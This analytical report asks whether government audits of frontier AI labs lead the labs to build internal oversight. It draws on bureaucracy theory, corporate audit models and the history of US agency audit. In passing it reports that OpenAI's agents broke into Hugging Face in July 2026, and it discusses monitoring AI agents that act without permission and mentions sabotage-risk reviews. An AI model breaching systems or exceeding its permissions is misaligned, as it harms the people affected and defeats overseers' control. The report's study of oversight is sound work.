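# Does Government Audit of Frontier AI Labs Produce Oversight Inside Them?

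## The question and the terms it needs

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their AI models, as CNA reported. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance. Outside pressure on these companies has therefore taken the form of a call for internal monitoring.

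The claim to be tested is that when government officials audit a frontier AI lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), the lab has more people checking its work from within than it would without the audit.

The idea comes from the study of bureaucracy, and its best-known version is by the economist Anthony Downs. It matters a lot for AI because outsiders see so little of a lab, while the people who work there are present every day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators get the same access to a model as an ordinary user, and that companies often change their systems without giving anyone outside an early look. If a few government auditors could cause a lab to hire many staff to check its work, and to listen to them, a small public effort would produce a lot of checking. If audit has no such effect,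 or if managers relax because someone else now does the checking, the auditors have to find every problem themselves.

### Three forms of external audit

In an external audit, people outside an organisation's chain of command examine it against a stated standard and report a finding. In a financial audit, for example, an accounting firm checks whether a company has prepared its accounts according to a recognised accounting standard and reports its conclusion. An expert who tries to break a lab's model and emails the engineers what she found has done something useful, but it isn't an audit because there is no stated standard and no reported finding.

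Such audits differ in who appoints the auditor, who pays and who receives the findings.

| Form | Who appoints | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government audit | A public body, which sends its own officials | The public body, from taxes or from fees on the industry | The public body, which decides how much to publish |
| Mandated private audit | Usually the company, because a law tells it to | Usually the company | The board, and anyone the law names, such as investors or a regulator |
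| Voluntary audit | The company, with no legal compulsion | Usually the company, sometimes a charitable funder | The company; others see what the contract lets them see |

Who pays the auditor matters because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the lab. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for the business of the companies they examine, and they cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients. The money could instead come from insurers, a common fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Evidence about how one form of audit affects internal oversight should therefore be applied to another only with care, since a lab that ignores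 an auditor it chose might respond quite differently to an official it can't replace.

Most outside examination of AI labs has so far been voluntary. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off, confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say developers can influence an examination's timing and scope and the publication of its results. In one of their better examples, Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. METR examined the company's methods, evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

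Some arrangements fit more than one of these forms. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models before release, but companies take part by choice. In August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models, and only a select group of companies, whose participation was also voluntary, would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs disliked the secrecy.

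Reviews of this kind count as government audits because public officials do the examining, but they are weak ones. A company that can decline the next review has some influence over the officials conducting this one, and outsiders can't judge a finding against a standard they haven't seen. By contrast, the government asked for the auditors that the six companies promised to hire in December, but officials won't do the examining themselves. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the accord behind that promise as nonbinding, so those audits are formally voluntary.

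### Three lines inside a company

Internal oversight means people inside an organisation whose job is to check their colleagues' work and report on it to the organisation's leaders or board. Banks and most other listed companies arrange it according to the "three lines" model, which Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Staff in the first line make and sell the product and are responsible for the risks that come with it. The second line provides expertise in managing those risks, and monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in core operations. It tests whether the other controls work and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) places the first two lines within management and internal audit outside it. External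 auditors and government supervisors are outside all three lines.

In a bank that lends to property developers, the loan officers who bring in the business own the risk that a borrower won't repay. A risk department limits how much the bank may lend to any one borrower, and questions loans that come near the limit. Internal audit checks a sample of files to see whether the risk department applied its limits, and tells the board if it didn't. It doesn't judge whether a particular loan was wise. An earlier version of Schuett's paper, *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), describes internal audit's role as supervising the supervisors, and lists Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan Chase among the companies that appear to have an internal audit team.

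The board needs the help because most of its members work part-time and depend on executives for their information. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer. He mentions the OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Schuett says it is difficult to tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

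An AI lab has the same positions to fill. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the first line to the department that develops and operates the AI system, the second to a risk management department, and the third to internal audit. Suppose a lab's training team tests how well a new model can help with a cyberattack, and a risk team decides whether the score is low enough for release. An internal auditor would want to know how the lab chose its tests, whether the people who interpreted the scores had also built the model, and whether the lab's own safety policy allowed the release. Schuett suggests that the auditor could find out by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

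When he wrote, he could find no public evidence of such a function at the frontier developers. OpenAI had a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks from its frontier models, which sounds like part of a second line, but he was unsure whether any of the labs had a central risk function.

Many AI researchers use "internal audit" for any audit by a company's own staff, including a safety team's tests of a model before release. From here on, this report uses the stricter sense from corporate governance, in which internal audit is the function that tests whether the safety team's procedures work and answers to the board. The safety team itself belongs to the first or second line.

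### Ordered, induced, or coming anyway

Suppose officials have audited a lab for a year and the lab now has a new oversight team. The team could have come about in several ways, and only one of them supports the claim that government audits produce oversight inside labs.

Ordered oversight is internal oversight that exists because a rule or agreement requires it. For instance, EU law requires banks to have an internal audit team, so finding one at a bank in Frankfurt shows that the bank obeys the law, but is almost no evidence of how banks respond to being watched. Counting ordered oversight in favour of the claim would make the claim nearly trivial, since companies will mostly set up internal teams when a government orders them to.

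Induced oversight is internal oversight that an organisation chooses to build because someone audits it. For example, a manager who expects an inspector in March may hire somebody in January to find the problems first. This is the interesting case, but it is hard to document. Brundage and colleagues think that the prospect of independent review may encourage companies to invest earlier in safeguards. They also report that the British and American institutes found safety issues before release, which the developers then fixed. These fixes are decent evidence that an audit can improve a product, but much weaker evidence that it induces oversight, because a developer can fix everything the inspector finds without hiring anyone to look for problems internally.

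The team might also have appeared without any audit, because of an accident or because customers wanted it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, traces the concern behind the White House accord partly to many AI cybersecurity incidents, above all the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's own agents broke into it in July 2026. A company might well set up a safety team after such a hack with no prompting from Washington. Customers can have a similar effect. Makers of consumer goods pay private laboratories to test their products if buyers avoid anything without a trusted certificate, and a company that needs certificates will probably want staff who know how to get them.

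The causes can also mix within one unit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them decide how to organise this. A lab that signs and gives the job to one person complies. If it hires thirty people where three would have satisfied the code, something other than the code's requirement must explain the other twenty-seven, and audit is only one possible explanation.

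Dates help only a little in telling the causes apart, because a firm can build an oversight unit in anticipation of an audit that hasn't started. Comparing the firm with similar ones that had the same accidents and customers but no auditor gives better evidence. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and they face many of the same pressures at the same time, so it makes sense to look for evidence first in government agencies and older industries.

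Schuett cites studies from such industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those studies examine what internal audit does once a company has it, which is a different question from this report's. Even on that question, the association could arise because careful companies are more likely to hire auditors.

### A ladder of five results

Knowing why a unit exists still leaves open whether it does anything. The possible results of an audit, as far as internal oversight goes, form a ladder:

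1. The unit exists.
2. It has staff and access to the information that it needs.
3. It reports independently of the managers whom it checks.
4. It finds problems that the outside auditor missed.
5. It changes decisions.

There is plenty of evidence that companies have internal audit teams, but little that those teams can see the files they need. Schuett's list of companies with such teams rests on their proxy statements, which public companies in the United States must file with the securities regulator. These filings are fair evidence that a team exists, but they don't show whether anyone will open the relevant files for it. Gomez and colleagues note that internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to a company's information, but also that access to a lab's code, logs and model evaluations increases the risk of a leak. A lab therefore has a respectable reason to show its auditors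 less than they need.

Staff and access also don't make a team independent. A well-funded team may depend on the head of research for its budget and promotions, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture even an internal audit function that formally reports to the board.

An independent team inside a lab may find problems that outsiders miss, because it works continuously, while an external audit typically covers a single point in time, and because labs may be reluctant to show outsiders sensitive research. These are reasons for optimism about the fourth rung, but they are no substitute for a list of problems that the inside team found and the outside auditor did not.

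The widest gap may be between finding a problem and changing a decision. According to Duball's summary, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, and that the company ignored them. Company emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, people inside the company saw the danger, but their warnings did not change the decision. Counting internal warnings would have made OpenAI's oversight look strong in those months. The example is imperfect because the staff may not have belonged to an oversight unit, and it is unclear from Duball's summary whether any outside auditor had looked at the same problem.

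Units don't have to climb the ladder in order. A safety researcher whom the chief executive trusts might stop a release without having a department or a reporting line to the board. A very good unit might also find almost nothing, because engineers take more care when they know it will review their work. A short list of findings is therefore hard to interpret, but a changed decision is easier if someone recorded what the managers intended to do before the unit objected.

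## Why supervising a bureaucracy breeds more supervisors

Anthony Downs thought economists and political scientists had largely ignored how officials make decisions, although he estimated that bureaus probably employed over 18 per cent of American workers. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) starts from the standard economic assumption that officials, like everyone else, pursue their own interests at least part of the time.

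Downs classifies officials by what they want. Climbers want power, income and prestige. Conservers want security and an easy life, so they dislike change. Others mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger. A zealot is loyal to one narrow policy, an advocate to a whole organisation, and a statesman to the nation. Because superiors decide on promotion, even a loyal official has a reason to care how they judge his work.

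The theory also assumes that finding out what is going on takes time and effort, and that nobody can absorb more than a small part of what happens in a large organisation. Leaders therefore rely on reports, and Downs expects every official who passes a report upwards to distort it. The distortions often add up instead of cancelling out. Downs gives no rate, but if each of five managers in a chain passed on nine-tenths of the bad news he received, about 59 per cent of it would reach the top. Orders are also distorted on their way down, as each manager interprets them to suit himself.

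Downs says that extra information channels, and ways of bypassing the middle levels, look wasteful but are necessary because they let leaders check how far the official channels distort information. The same reasoning applies to politicians who supervise a department from outside. In a formal model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, a bureau misstates the costs and benefits of its programmes, and politicians who expect this set up a monitoring system, which changes the bureau's behaviour because it might be caught.

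### The laws of control

Downs's law of control is that "any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another." His examples were the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' spending plans for the president, and the General Accounting Office, which audited agencies for Congress. He gave no argument for the law in the paper. He had to condense a book of about 180,000 words into 3,300, so he listed his hypotheses without explanation.

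In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) calls the tendency of supervision to create more supervisors the law of control duplication, and adds two related laws. Under the law of counter control, the harder a leader tries to control subordinates, the harder they try to evade or counteract that control. Under the law of ever expanding control, monitoring bodies tend to require steadily more reports, in steadily more detail, regardless of changes in the amount or nature of the activity they monitor.

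None of these laws implies that the supervised organisation will acquire a monitor of its own. The Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office both stood outside the agencies they watched. For frontier AI, control duplication predicts bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and perhaps later another body to check the institute, but it doesn't predict that OpenAI will hire more people to check its own work. Downs's 1964 paper therefore doesn't by itself support the claim that government audits produce oversight inside labs.

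Such an argument is at least possible, because external control doesn't have to replace internal control. Tannenbaum (1962) assumed that the total amount of control in an organisation can vary, so that workers can gain influence without managers losing any, and presented some evidence that organisations with more control at every level are more effective. But he was writing about levels within one hierarchy, and his evidence is an association, so it doesn't show that an external auditor would cause internal controls to grow.

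### From an outside auditor to an inside monitor

Suppose a government office starts to audit a lab and asks for a monthly list of every time one of the lab's AI agents did something it had no permission to do. The office asks for this list because it lacks the resources to watch the agents itself.

Somebody at the lab now has to compile the list. At first an engineer does it on Friday afternoons. She has to decide what counts as permission, search the logs and ask other teams for explanations, and she would rather be doing her own work. If the requests continue, the lab will probably give the job to someone full time. This follows almost automatically from the request, but so far the lab has gained only a clerk, who may not be very reliable. Stockfisch, who studied American defence management for RAND, argued that the quality of an institution's information depends on the incentives of the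 people who produce it. If the clerk's boss would like a short list, the clerk will be tempted to produce one.

For the clerk to become a monitor, the lab's leaders have to want to know what is on the list before the government does. Downs gives them a motive. He says top officials realise that much of what goes on beneath them makes no sense in terms of the organisation's formal goals. Such an official therefore "fears thorough investigations by outsiders" and goes to great lengths not to attract them. Since the ordinary reports are distorted, a frightened leader who wants to find trouble first needs people who can go around the managers and look for themselves. Downs discussed the fear of investigation and the need to bypass the hierarchy in neighbouring passages without connecting them, but together they make a decent argument for induced oversight.

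The argument holds only if the leader prefers knowing about problems to not knowing. A chief executive might reason that an auditor can't find a problem in the files if nobody has written it down. Whether he thinks this way depends on how likely the auditor is to discover the problem anyway, and on how much worse off the executive would be if it emerged that he had never looked.

Once the work is regular, the lab is likely to give it to a counterpart unit, a unit set up to deal with a particular outside overseer. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson argued that an organisation that deals with several kinds of outsiders tends to divide them into groups and set up a unit for each. On this view, a lab that answers to a European regulator and an American testing centre, which use different forms and vocabulary, would end up with two sets of specialists.

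The unit's work then makes it easier for the government office to ask for more. Before the lab had a monthly list of incidents, a request to sort them by severity would have sounded unreasonable, but now the unit can do it in an afternoon. The officials who run the audit also have an incentive to keep adding questions, because their superiors will blame them for an accident that another question would have caught and probably won't promote them for abolishing a form. As the questions multiply, the unit needs more staff to answer them.

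The historical evidence for this last step is mixed. Van Loo (2019) found in *Regulatory Monitors* that since the Civil War the largest American federal regulators have steadily gained power to collect firms' documents and enter their premises without suspecting them of anything. Regulators often gained these powers after a crisis, however, so the growth may owe more to disasters than to any tendency of monitoring to produce more monitoring. The demands don't always grow, either. The General Accounting Office (GAO), one of Downs's own two examples, reported in *Paperwork Reduction* (1989) that the burden of federal paperwork on people and firms had shown little real change in recent years. A few years without growth don't refute a law about a tendency, but they suggest that something, perhaps a budget or an irritated Congress, can restrain it.

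### Units that shield an organisation from its overseer

A counterpart unit can start to help the lab evade oversight once it becomes the auditor's main point of contact. An official who might previously have called an engineer and got a frank answer now sends questions to staff whose job is to answer them, and who can decide how much to say.

Thompson's account explains why an organisation might like this arrangement even if nobody in it means to deceive anyone. He held that organisations try to protect their technical core, the part that does the main work, from outside disturbances. He called this buffering. A factory, for example, keeps a stock of steel so that its machines can run when a delivery is late. In a lab, the technical core is the staff who design and train models, and an auditor's questions are a disturbance. A unit that answers the questions without bothering the researchers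 serves as a buffer, and it could leave their behaviour unchanged even if its managers were entirely honest.

Internal oversight requires nearly the opposite. A monitor has to interrupt the researchers, ask to see things they would rather not show, and sometimes get them to stop. The same ten people might do both jobs, and an organisation chart wouldn't show which they spend their time on. It would help to know whether the unit ever brings the lab's leaders bad news that no outsider asked about, because a unit that served only as a buffer would have no reason to do so.

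Downs's theory gives some reason to expect buffers. He says that leaders prize personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates because every leader has to do things that would be very embarrassing in public and needs people who will keep quiet about them. A chief executive may well value discretion over curiosity when choosing someone to face the government's auditors. The law of counter control also suggests buffers, since subordinates gain more from a good one when the auditor presses harder. Jones (1969), in *The Control of Complex Work Organisations*, similarly argued that all managerial controls, not just badly designed ones, invite manipulation by people lower down. He relied on general arguments and illustrations from one organisation, which seems weak support for a claim about all controls.

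It is hard to hide a problem from an auditor without knowing about it, so an evasive unit may end up with the best records of the lab's failures. Those records could be useful to a new chief executive, or to an employee who decides to talk to a journalist. A unit that used the records itself would be much better, but even an evasive one can leave the organisation knowing more about its own faults than it did before.

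### Overseers with no way to coerce

The chain depends on leaders who worry about the auditor. Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, argued that public bodies are harder to regulate than private ones, so the head of one government agency may have little to fear from another. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, sorts their reasons into four obstacles.

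Government agencies are harder to regulate than private companies, partly because financial threats work less well on them. The American government can threaten to cut off a private hospital's payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, but this didn't work on Veterans Administration hospitals, which had their own funds from Congress. Public bodies also have competing goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, polluted more than most private utilities and could reply that its mission was to supply cheap electricity to poor people. The government can end a company's contract or take it to court, but an agency that regulates another agency has no control over its budget, staff or structure. Agencies are also independent of one another, so one that dislikes an order can look for allies elsewhere in government. Most constitutional scholars thought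 the courts could not settle such disputes.

If Wilson and Rachal are right, an audited agency may send in its reports and otherwise carry on as before. Audit would then add a clerk to handle the reports but no further supervisors. Their argument also implies that audit would work better on labs than on agencies, because a lab can lose contracts and a court can give it orders. Poor results from auditing agencies would then be weak evidence about auditing labs.

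Koppell doubts that the contrast is so sharp. He points out that Wilson and Rachal's examples are all of public bodies, so they never showed that private ones are easier to regulate. Withholding money from hospitals is a blunt penalty that would defeat its own purpose, and politicians are unlikely to use it. Regulators of private firms also have to balance competing goals, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it had to both keep airlines safe and promote the industry. Koppell coded existing case studies to compare the two groups and found no dramatic difference in how regulators dealt with them, although public bodies stood out in the culture of the relationship and in how far judges became involved. This result is preliminary because he used few cases and coded them himself. His point about withholding money also applies to AI, since a government that depends on a lab's models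 may find it very hard to stop buying them.

An overseer may not need formal sanctions to have influence. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, cites research by Herbert Kaufman which found that avoiding embarrassment is a key priority for agency heads. A public scolding from a congressional committee makes it harder for them to motivate their staff and damages their relations with interest groups and other agencies. If leaders fear embarrassment, an auditor who can publish findings has some power even without the ability to impose fines, and an auditor who has promised confidentiality has given up much of that power.

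### Overseers who leave the work to each other

Downs's laws suggest that overseers multiply. Gailmard shows that more overseers can mean less auditing, even if they all want the same thing.

In his model, two overseers, such as two committees of Congress, pay an agency to carry out a project. The project costs D = θ − ξ, where θ is the cost the agency can't control and ξ is the amount it saves through effort. Both overseers see the bill, D, but only the agency knows θ, so a high bill could mean that the job was difficult or that the agency made little effort. Each overseer can buy an audit at price C. The audit reveals θ with probability π, and both overseers learn the result, whoever buys it.

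Take the simplest case, in which the overseers are alike and an audit always works (π = 1). One audit is then enough. Call its value to each overseer X, and let Z be a private benefit that goes only to the one who ordered it, such as favourable publicity. An overseer looking after its own interests will pay for the audit if C is less than X + Z. The two together would gain 2X + Z from it. They therefore audit too little whenever

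X + Z < C < 2X + Z.

If X is 10, Z is 2 and an audit costs 15, each overseer would gain only 12 from auditing the agency, which is less than the audit costs. Neither overseer therefore audits it, although one audit would have been worth 22 to the two of them combined.

When an audit can fail, a second audit might succeed where the first did not. Let B be what each overseer gains from knowing θ, and let π be the probability that an audit works. The first audit is worth πB to each overseer, and the second is worth π(1 − π)B. If B is 10 and π is 0.8, the first is worth 8 and the second 1.6. A good first audit leaves little for a second one to add, so each overseer has a strong reason to let the other go first. Gailmard finds that better auditing methods can therefore leave the overseers worse off.

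The agency's effort also falls. Even a single overseer who doesn't know θ accepts less than the ideal effort, because demanding more would mean overpaying agencies that have easy jobs and claim to have hard ones. With two overseers who set their rewards separately, the term that lowers effort enters the equation twice. An audit that reveals θ returns effort to the ideal level. Audits are therefore very valuable in this model, but the overseers still may not buy them.

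The model doesn't cover whether the agency sets up monitors of its own, since the agency chooses only how hard to work. But it is relevant to whether audits lead to internal oversight, because leaders respond to the chance that somebody will really look. If the British and American testing institutes shared all their results, each would have some reason to leave the most expensive tests to the other. A lab might then need two counterpart units to handle the correspondence while having little to fear from either institute. Publicity makes each institute less inclined to leave tests to the other, because an overseer who gets the credit for a finding has a larger Z and is more willing to pay for testing.

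### Which of Downs's premises hold for a company

Downs's theory is about bureaus, which he defines by four conditions. A bureau is large, meaning its highest-ranking members personally know fewer than half of its members. Most members work there full time and depend on the job for most of their income. The organisation hires, promotes and keeps people based on some assessment of their work, rather than on their social class or election by outsiders. Most of what it produces is not valued through voluntary exchange in an outside market.

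General Motors fails the last condition because it sells cars, and Downs says it isn't a bureau. But he adds that parts of such a company can be bureaus, and gives the example of the public relations department of Chevrolet, a General Motors brand. Likewise, a frontier AI lab as a whole isn't a bureau, because it sells access to its models. But its safety staff can be one, since nobody outside the lab buys their work, which is often a warning or a delay.

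The size condition gives the opposite result. A lab with several thousand employees meets it easily, but a safety team of forty people whose head knows all of them is too small to be a bureau. The team's members can still be what Downs calls bureaucrats, his word for anyone who works for a large organisation, earns a major part of his income there, owes his hiring, promotion and continued employment mainly to how he does his job, and produces something with no market price. He says such people exist even at a retailer like Sears, Roebuck. His account of how officials behave can therefore apply to the safety team's members.

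Most of a lab's staff probably depend on their jobs, but less than civil servants do. A researcher whose shares have made her rich, or who could join a competitor next week, can risk annoying her boss. Superiors decide promotions throughout the company, but this does more harm among the safety staff because the superior who assesses them may also be in charge of the work they criticise.

The assumption of self-interest applies to engineers and safety staff alike, though their mix of motives may differ. People who join a safety team because they fear what AI could do resemble Downs's zealots, and a zealot should make a determined inspector. But according to Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of student notes on the 1967 book, he thought zealots antagonise colleagues by refusing to be impartial and almost never reach high administrative posts.

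Information is hard to gather and reports get distorted even in organizations that operate in a market. *Control in Large Organizations* names large corporations, along with government budgets and whole economies, as places where control is difficult because different people know different things. Prices do give a company's leaders a check that the head of a ministry lacks. If a sales manager exaggerates, the revenue figures will make that clear fairly soon. But they won't reveal that a manager exaggerated how carefully his team tested a model for dangerous abilities, at least until something goes wrong. A chief executive who is well informed about sales may therefore be as poorly informed about safety as any minister.

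Company leaders can fear outside investigation as much as officials do. That fear and distorted internal reports are all the argument for induced oversight needs, so it can apply to a lab whether or not the lab is a bureau. The lack of a market matters more for what happens to the monitors later. A safety team has no revenue with which to defend its budget, as a sales team does, so it depends on what its superiors think of it. A government auditor who keeps asking for the safety team's work serves as something close to a customer.

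## What audit did inside government agencies

Downs was writing about government agencies, and American ones have had an outside auditor since 1921, long enough to show whether audit makes an organisation build monitors of its own. These agencies do have many internal monitors, but mostly because Congress ordered them, and agency heads often refused to give the monitors enough staff.

### Internal audit in American federal agencies

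Until the late 1940s the GAO tried to examine every payment the government made. It then cut its workforce, handed jobs such as checking vouchers to the agencies, and began to review their financial controls instead, according to GAO's history of the period. The Budget and Accounting Procedures Act of 1950 gave this change a legal basis. It required the head of each agency to maintain internal controls, including "appropriate internal audit", and required the GAO to consider how well those controls worked when planning its own audits.

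Internal audit under the Act was therefore oversight that agencies were ordered to carry out. Some of the new checking inside agencies also replaced checking that the GAO had given up, so agencies could do much more checking without any increase across the government as a whole.

By June 1975 the agencies' audit organisations had 11,647 staff, according to GAO's *An Overview of Federal Internal Audit* (1976). This figure greatly overstates the number of internal monitors, because it includes 3,367 people at the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audited contractors, and because many of the others spent part of their time auditing state and local governments that received federal grants. Without the contract auditors the total was 8,280, or about one for every 360 federal employees.

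Some agencies didn't set up an internal audit unit, despite the legal requirement. The National Gallery of Art had a collection worth more than $225 million and no internal audit. Its treasurer agreed in principle that it needed some, but thought the gallery was too small for full-time audit staff. The agencies that regulated business also had almost no internal audit. The Interstate Commerce Commission employed auditors to examine railways, and they spent 1 or 2 per cent of their effort auditing the commission itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no internal audit group, although it formed a temporary one in 1975 after the GAO recommended an internal audit. This is about the closest example in this history of outside audit leading an agency to create internal oversight, but the law had already required internal audit for 25 years.

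Many of the audit units that existed had too few staff to do much. The Veterans Administration had 70 auditors for $16.7 billion of annual spending, or nearly $240 million each. At that staffing level, each hospital would get a management audit about once every 20 years. The agency's auditors had never reviewed the controls on computer processing at a data centre that paid out $7.4 billion in pensions and compensation in a year. The Small Business Administration cut its audit staff from 53 in 1967 to 22 in 1974. It then got permission to expand to 40, but stopped after filling seven posts because of a general cut in government jobs.

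Agency heads knew about the audit staff shortages. Nearly every audit organisation wrote an annual plan, and many of these plans showed that the organisation had too few people to carry out the work, but GAO found that managers generally did nothing about the shortage. GAO's later report, *Federal Civilian Audit Organizations Have Often Been Unsuccessful in Obtaining Additional Staff*, found that agencies themselves turned down about 60 per cent of the extra posts their auditors requested. The Office of Management and Budget, which controls agencies' budgets for the president, then refused many of the rest.

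These refusals count against the argument that leaders who fear outside investigators will hire people to find trouble first. An agency head who feared the GAO would presumably have asked for the extra auditors, even if the budget office was likely to say no. Perhaps agency heads saw little chance of getting the posts and didn't want to waste a request. But the refusals also fit Wilson and Rachal's view that one government body has little to fear from another. If that view explains them, they are weaker evidence about AI labs.

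Outside demands could even reduce internal audit. Federal grants to state and local governments grew from about $2 billion in 1950 to almost $60 billion in 1976, and the laws creating grant programmes often required audits at fixed intervals, such as every two years. The agencies' internal auditors did much of this work, which left them less time to examine their own agencies. A lab with a small oversight team could have the same problem if a new law required the team to do a lot of testing and the lab hired nobody to help.

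The GAO had more success when it examined the internal auditors themselves. Between July 1966 and May 1970 it issued 42 reports on them (GAO, 1970). In most agencies the chief internal auditor answered to an official, usually an assistant secretary, who also ran budgeting, accounting or data processing, so an auditor who found problems in the accounts could have to report them to the person responsible. The GAO suggested that auditors report to the head of the agency. Most agencies declined, but promised that their auditors would be free to work objectively. Where auditors had been placed lower still, agencies were generally willing to move them up to the assistant secretary's level. The Department of Commerce merged its scattered audit groups, and the Veterans Administration combined its two.

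These changes show outside audit improving the independence of internal monitors, at least on paper, without a specific order. They also suggest a mechanism other than fear. GAO used agencies' internal audit work in place of its own wherever it could, after testing whether the work was good enough. Better internal auditors saved GAO work, so it had a practical reason to push for them.

Agencies' record of acting on their auditors' findings is less encouraging. GAO later cited unresolved findings at 34 agencies, from nearly 14,000 audit reports and involving $4.3 billion. Managers had not necessarily ignored these findings, since some disputes take a long time to settle, but GAO thought most agencies were taking too long.

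### Inspectors general

In 1978 Congress tried to give internal monitors more power. The Inspector General Act created offices inside federal departments and gave them a good deal of independence. They can hire their own staff, see agency records and report directly to Congress. But this oversight, too, was created by order of Congress.

The main study of these offices is *Monitoring Government*, by the political scientist Paul Light. Light argues that the inspectors mainly monitored compliance, which means they looked for broken rules. According to Hood and Scott's summary in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age* (2000), he argues that this came at the expense of building up agencies' ability to do their work well. If a housing department keeps paying grants to people who don't qualify, for example, a compliance monitor finds the wrongful payments and names the officials who approved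 them. Someone trying to improve the department's ability to do its work might discover that the officials had no way to check an applicant's income, and get them one. Light also thought that Congress and successive presidents kept adding to the reports and rules they imposed on agencies, much as Downs's law of ever expanding control predicts.

At a U.S. House hearing 40 years after the Act, a speaker said that in the last fiscal year the inspectors had identified potential savings of more than $45 billion on a budget of $2.7 billion, or about $17 for every dollar spent. A recommendation to cancel a contract counts towards that total even if the department keeps the contract, and the figure doesn't show which problems the GAO would have found anyway. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, complained in *Shining a Brighter Light on the Work of Our Federal Watchdogs*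 that agencies had left thousands of the inspectors' recommendations unimplemented. Some of those recommendations may have been bad, but a large backlog is to be expected if Congress can order a department to have a monitor but can't so easily make the department follow the monitor's advice.

The monitors' independence isn't permanent either. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) describe a threat to both the independence and the effectiveness of inspectors general.

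### School districts and federal money

American school districts are a better place to look for induced oversight, because they get most of their money from state and local sources and vary widely in how much they depend on federal funds. Kirst (1995) compares the system to a picket fence. Each picket is a programme, such as special education, with its own administrators at every level of government and its own auditors, who check that the programme's money isn't spent on anything else. Thompson's theory predicts a separate unit for each outside party, and the local administrators come close to that. Kirst's comparison doesn't show how many of these administrators a district would have employed without the federal rules.

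The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 offers a rough test. It made federal money conditional on reports about pupils' results, teachers' qualifications and other matters. In *No Child Left Behind and Administrative Costs*, Neely (2015) expected districts that relied more on federal money to work harder to comply, and so to spend more on administration. He followed 1,790 districts in seven states from the 2000–01 school year to 2009–10. His model controlled for size, poverty and the share of pupils with special educational plans.

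In 2000–01, before the Act, he found no significant relationship between a district's dependence on federal money and its administrative spending. Afterwards, for each extra percentage point of revenue that came from Washington, a district's annual spending per pupil on support services, which include administration, business costs and data processing, grew by about $2.30 more each year. A ten-point difference in dependence therefore corresponds to $23 a year, compared with underlying growth of about $114 a year for an otherwise average district in North Carolina, the comparison state. In the narrower category of school boards and the offices of principals and superintendents, each extra point was associated with only about 40 cents of additional growth.

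Neely calls these effects small, and they are hard to interpret. Spending on teaching also grew faster in the dependent districts, by about $2.20 per pupil for each point, so these districts may simply have had more money for everything. Dependence on federal money was also closely correlated with poverty, so the effects of the two are hard to separate even in a model that includes both. Most importantly for this report, Neely measured spending rather than monitors. A district that bought a database and hired someone to fill in federal forms would look the same in the spending data as one that hired someone to check whether its schools were reporting honestly.

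The earlier studies that Neely reviews had mixed results. Simon found that districts in Washington state with more federal and state revenue spent less per pupil on administration. Baker found that federal money was associated with a larger share of staff in administration, but not a larger share of spending. Neely also found that the growth in administrative spending slowed over the decade, perhaps because districts got used to the rules. Under Downs's law, the demands and the staff who answer them should keep growing.

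*Centralization and Subnational Capacity*, another study of the same Act, examined local bodies' capacity as well as their spending. Greater central control coincided with disruption to their existing administrative capacity, but it added technical capacity where they had been weak. Most of the new capacity appeared in counties with little poverty. Outside demands may therefore build more capacity inside organisations that can afford to respond. That would be a hopeful sign for frontier AI labs, although a lab that can afford monitors may not want to pay for them.

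### Britain's regulators of government

*Regulation Inside Government* (Hood, James and colleagues, 1998) counted the British public bodies that set standards for other public bodies and monitor them at arm's length, such as prison inspectors and public auditors. It concluded that this activity was comparable in scale to the regulation of business and had grown sharply over two decades, while public organisations in general had shrunk substantially. The growth therefore can't have come simply from there being more government to inspect.

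This is decent evidence that overseers multiply, as Downs predicted. But they are all outside the bodies they inspect, so their number isn't evidence for even the bottom rung of the ladder.

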